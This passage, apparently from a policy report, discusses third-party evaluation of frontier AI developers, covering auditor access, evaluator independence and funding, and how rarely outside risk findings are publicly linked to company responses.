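The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection to relying on access. An auditor with access to every system might still ask the wrong questions, use a poor grader or lack the freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer. For a joint estimate, the claim could be that the tested weights match the deployed ones or that the developer reported every run.

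Auditors also need independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in developers' reports on 75 model releases and found that the developers had done 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each developer to host several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree. Having several evaluators would also help a joint estimate, because a single auditor working for every developer could repeat the same mistake at each one, as a shared grader could.

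Even sound findings may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Outsiders therefore usually could not tell whether an evaluation had led to a fix. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the figure does not measure how often they ignored a warning.
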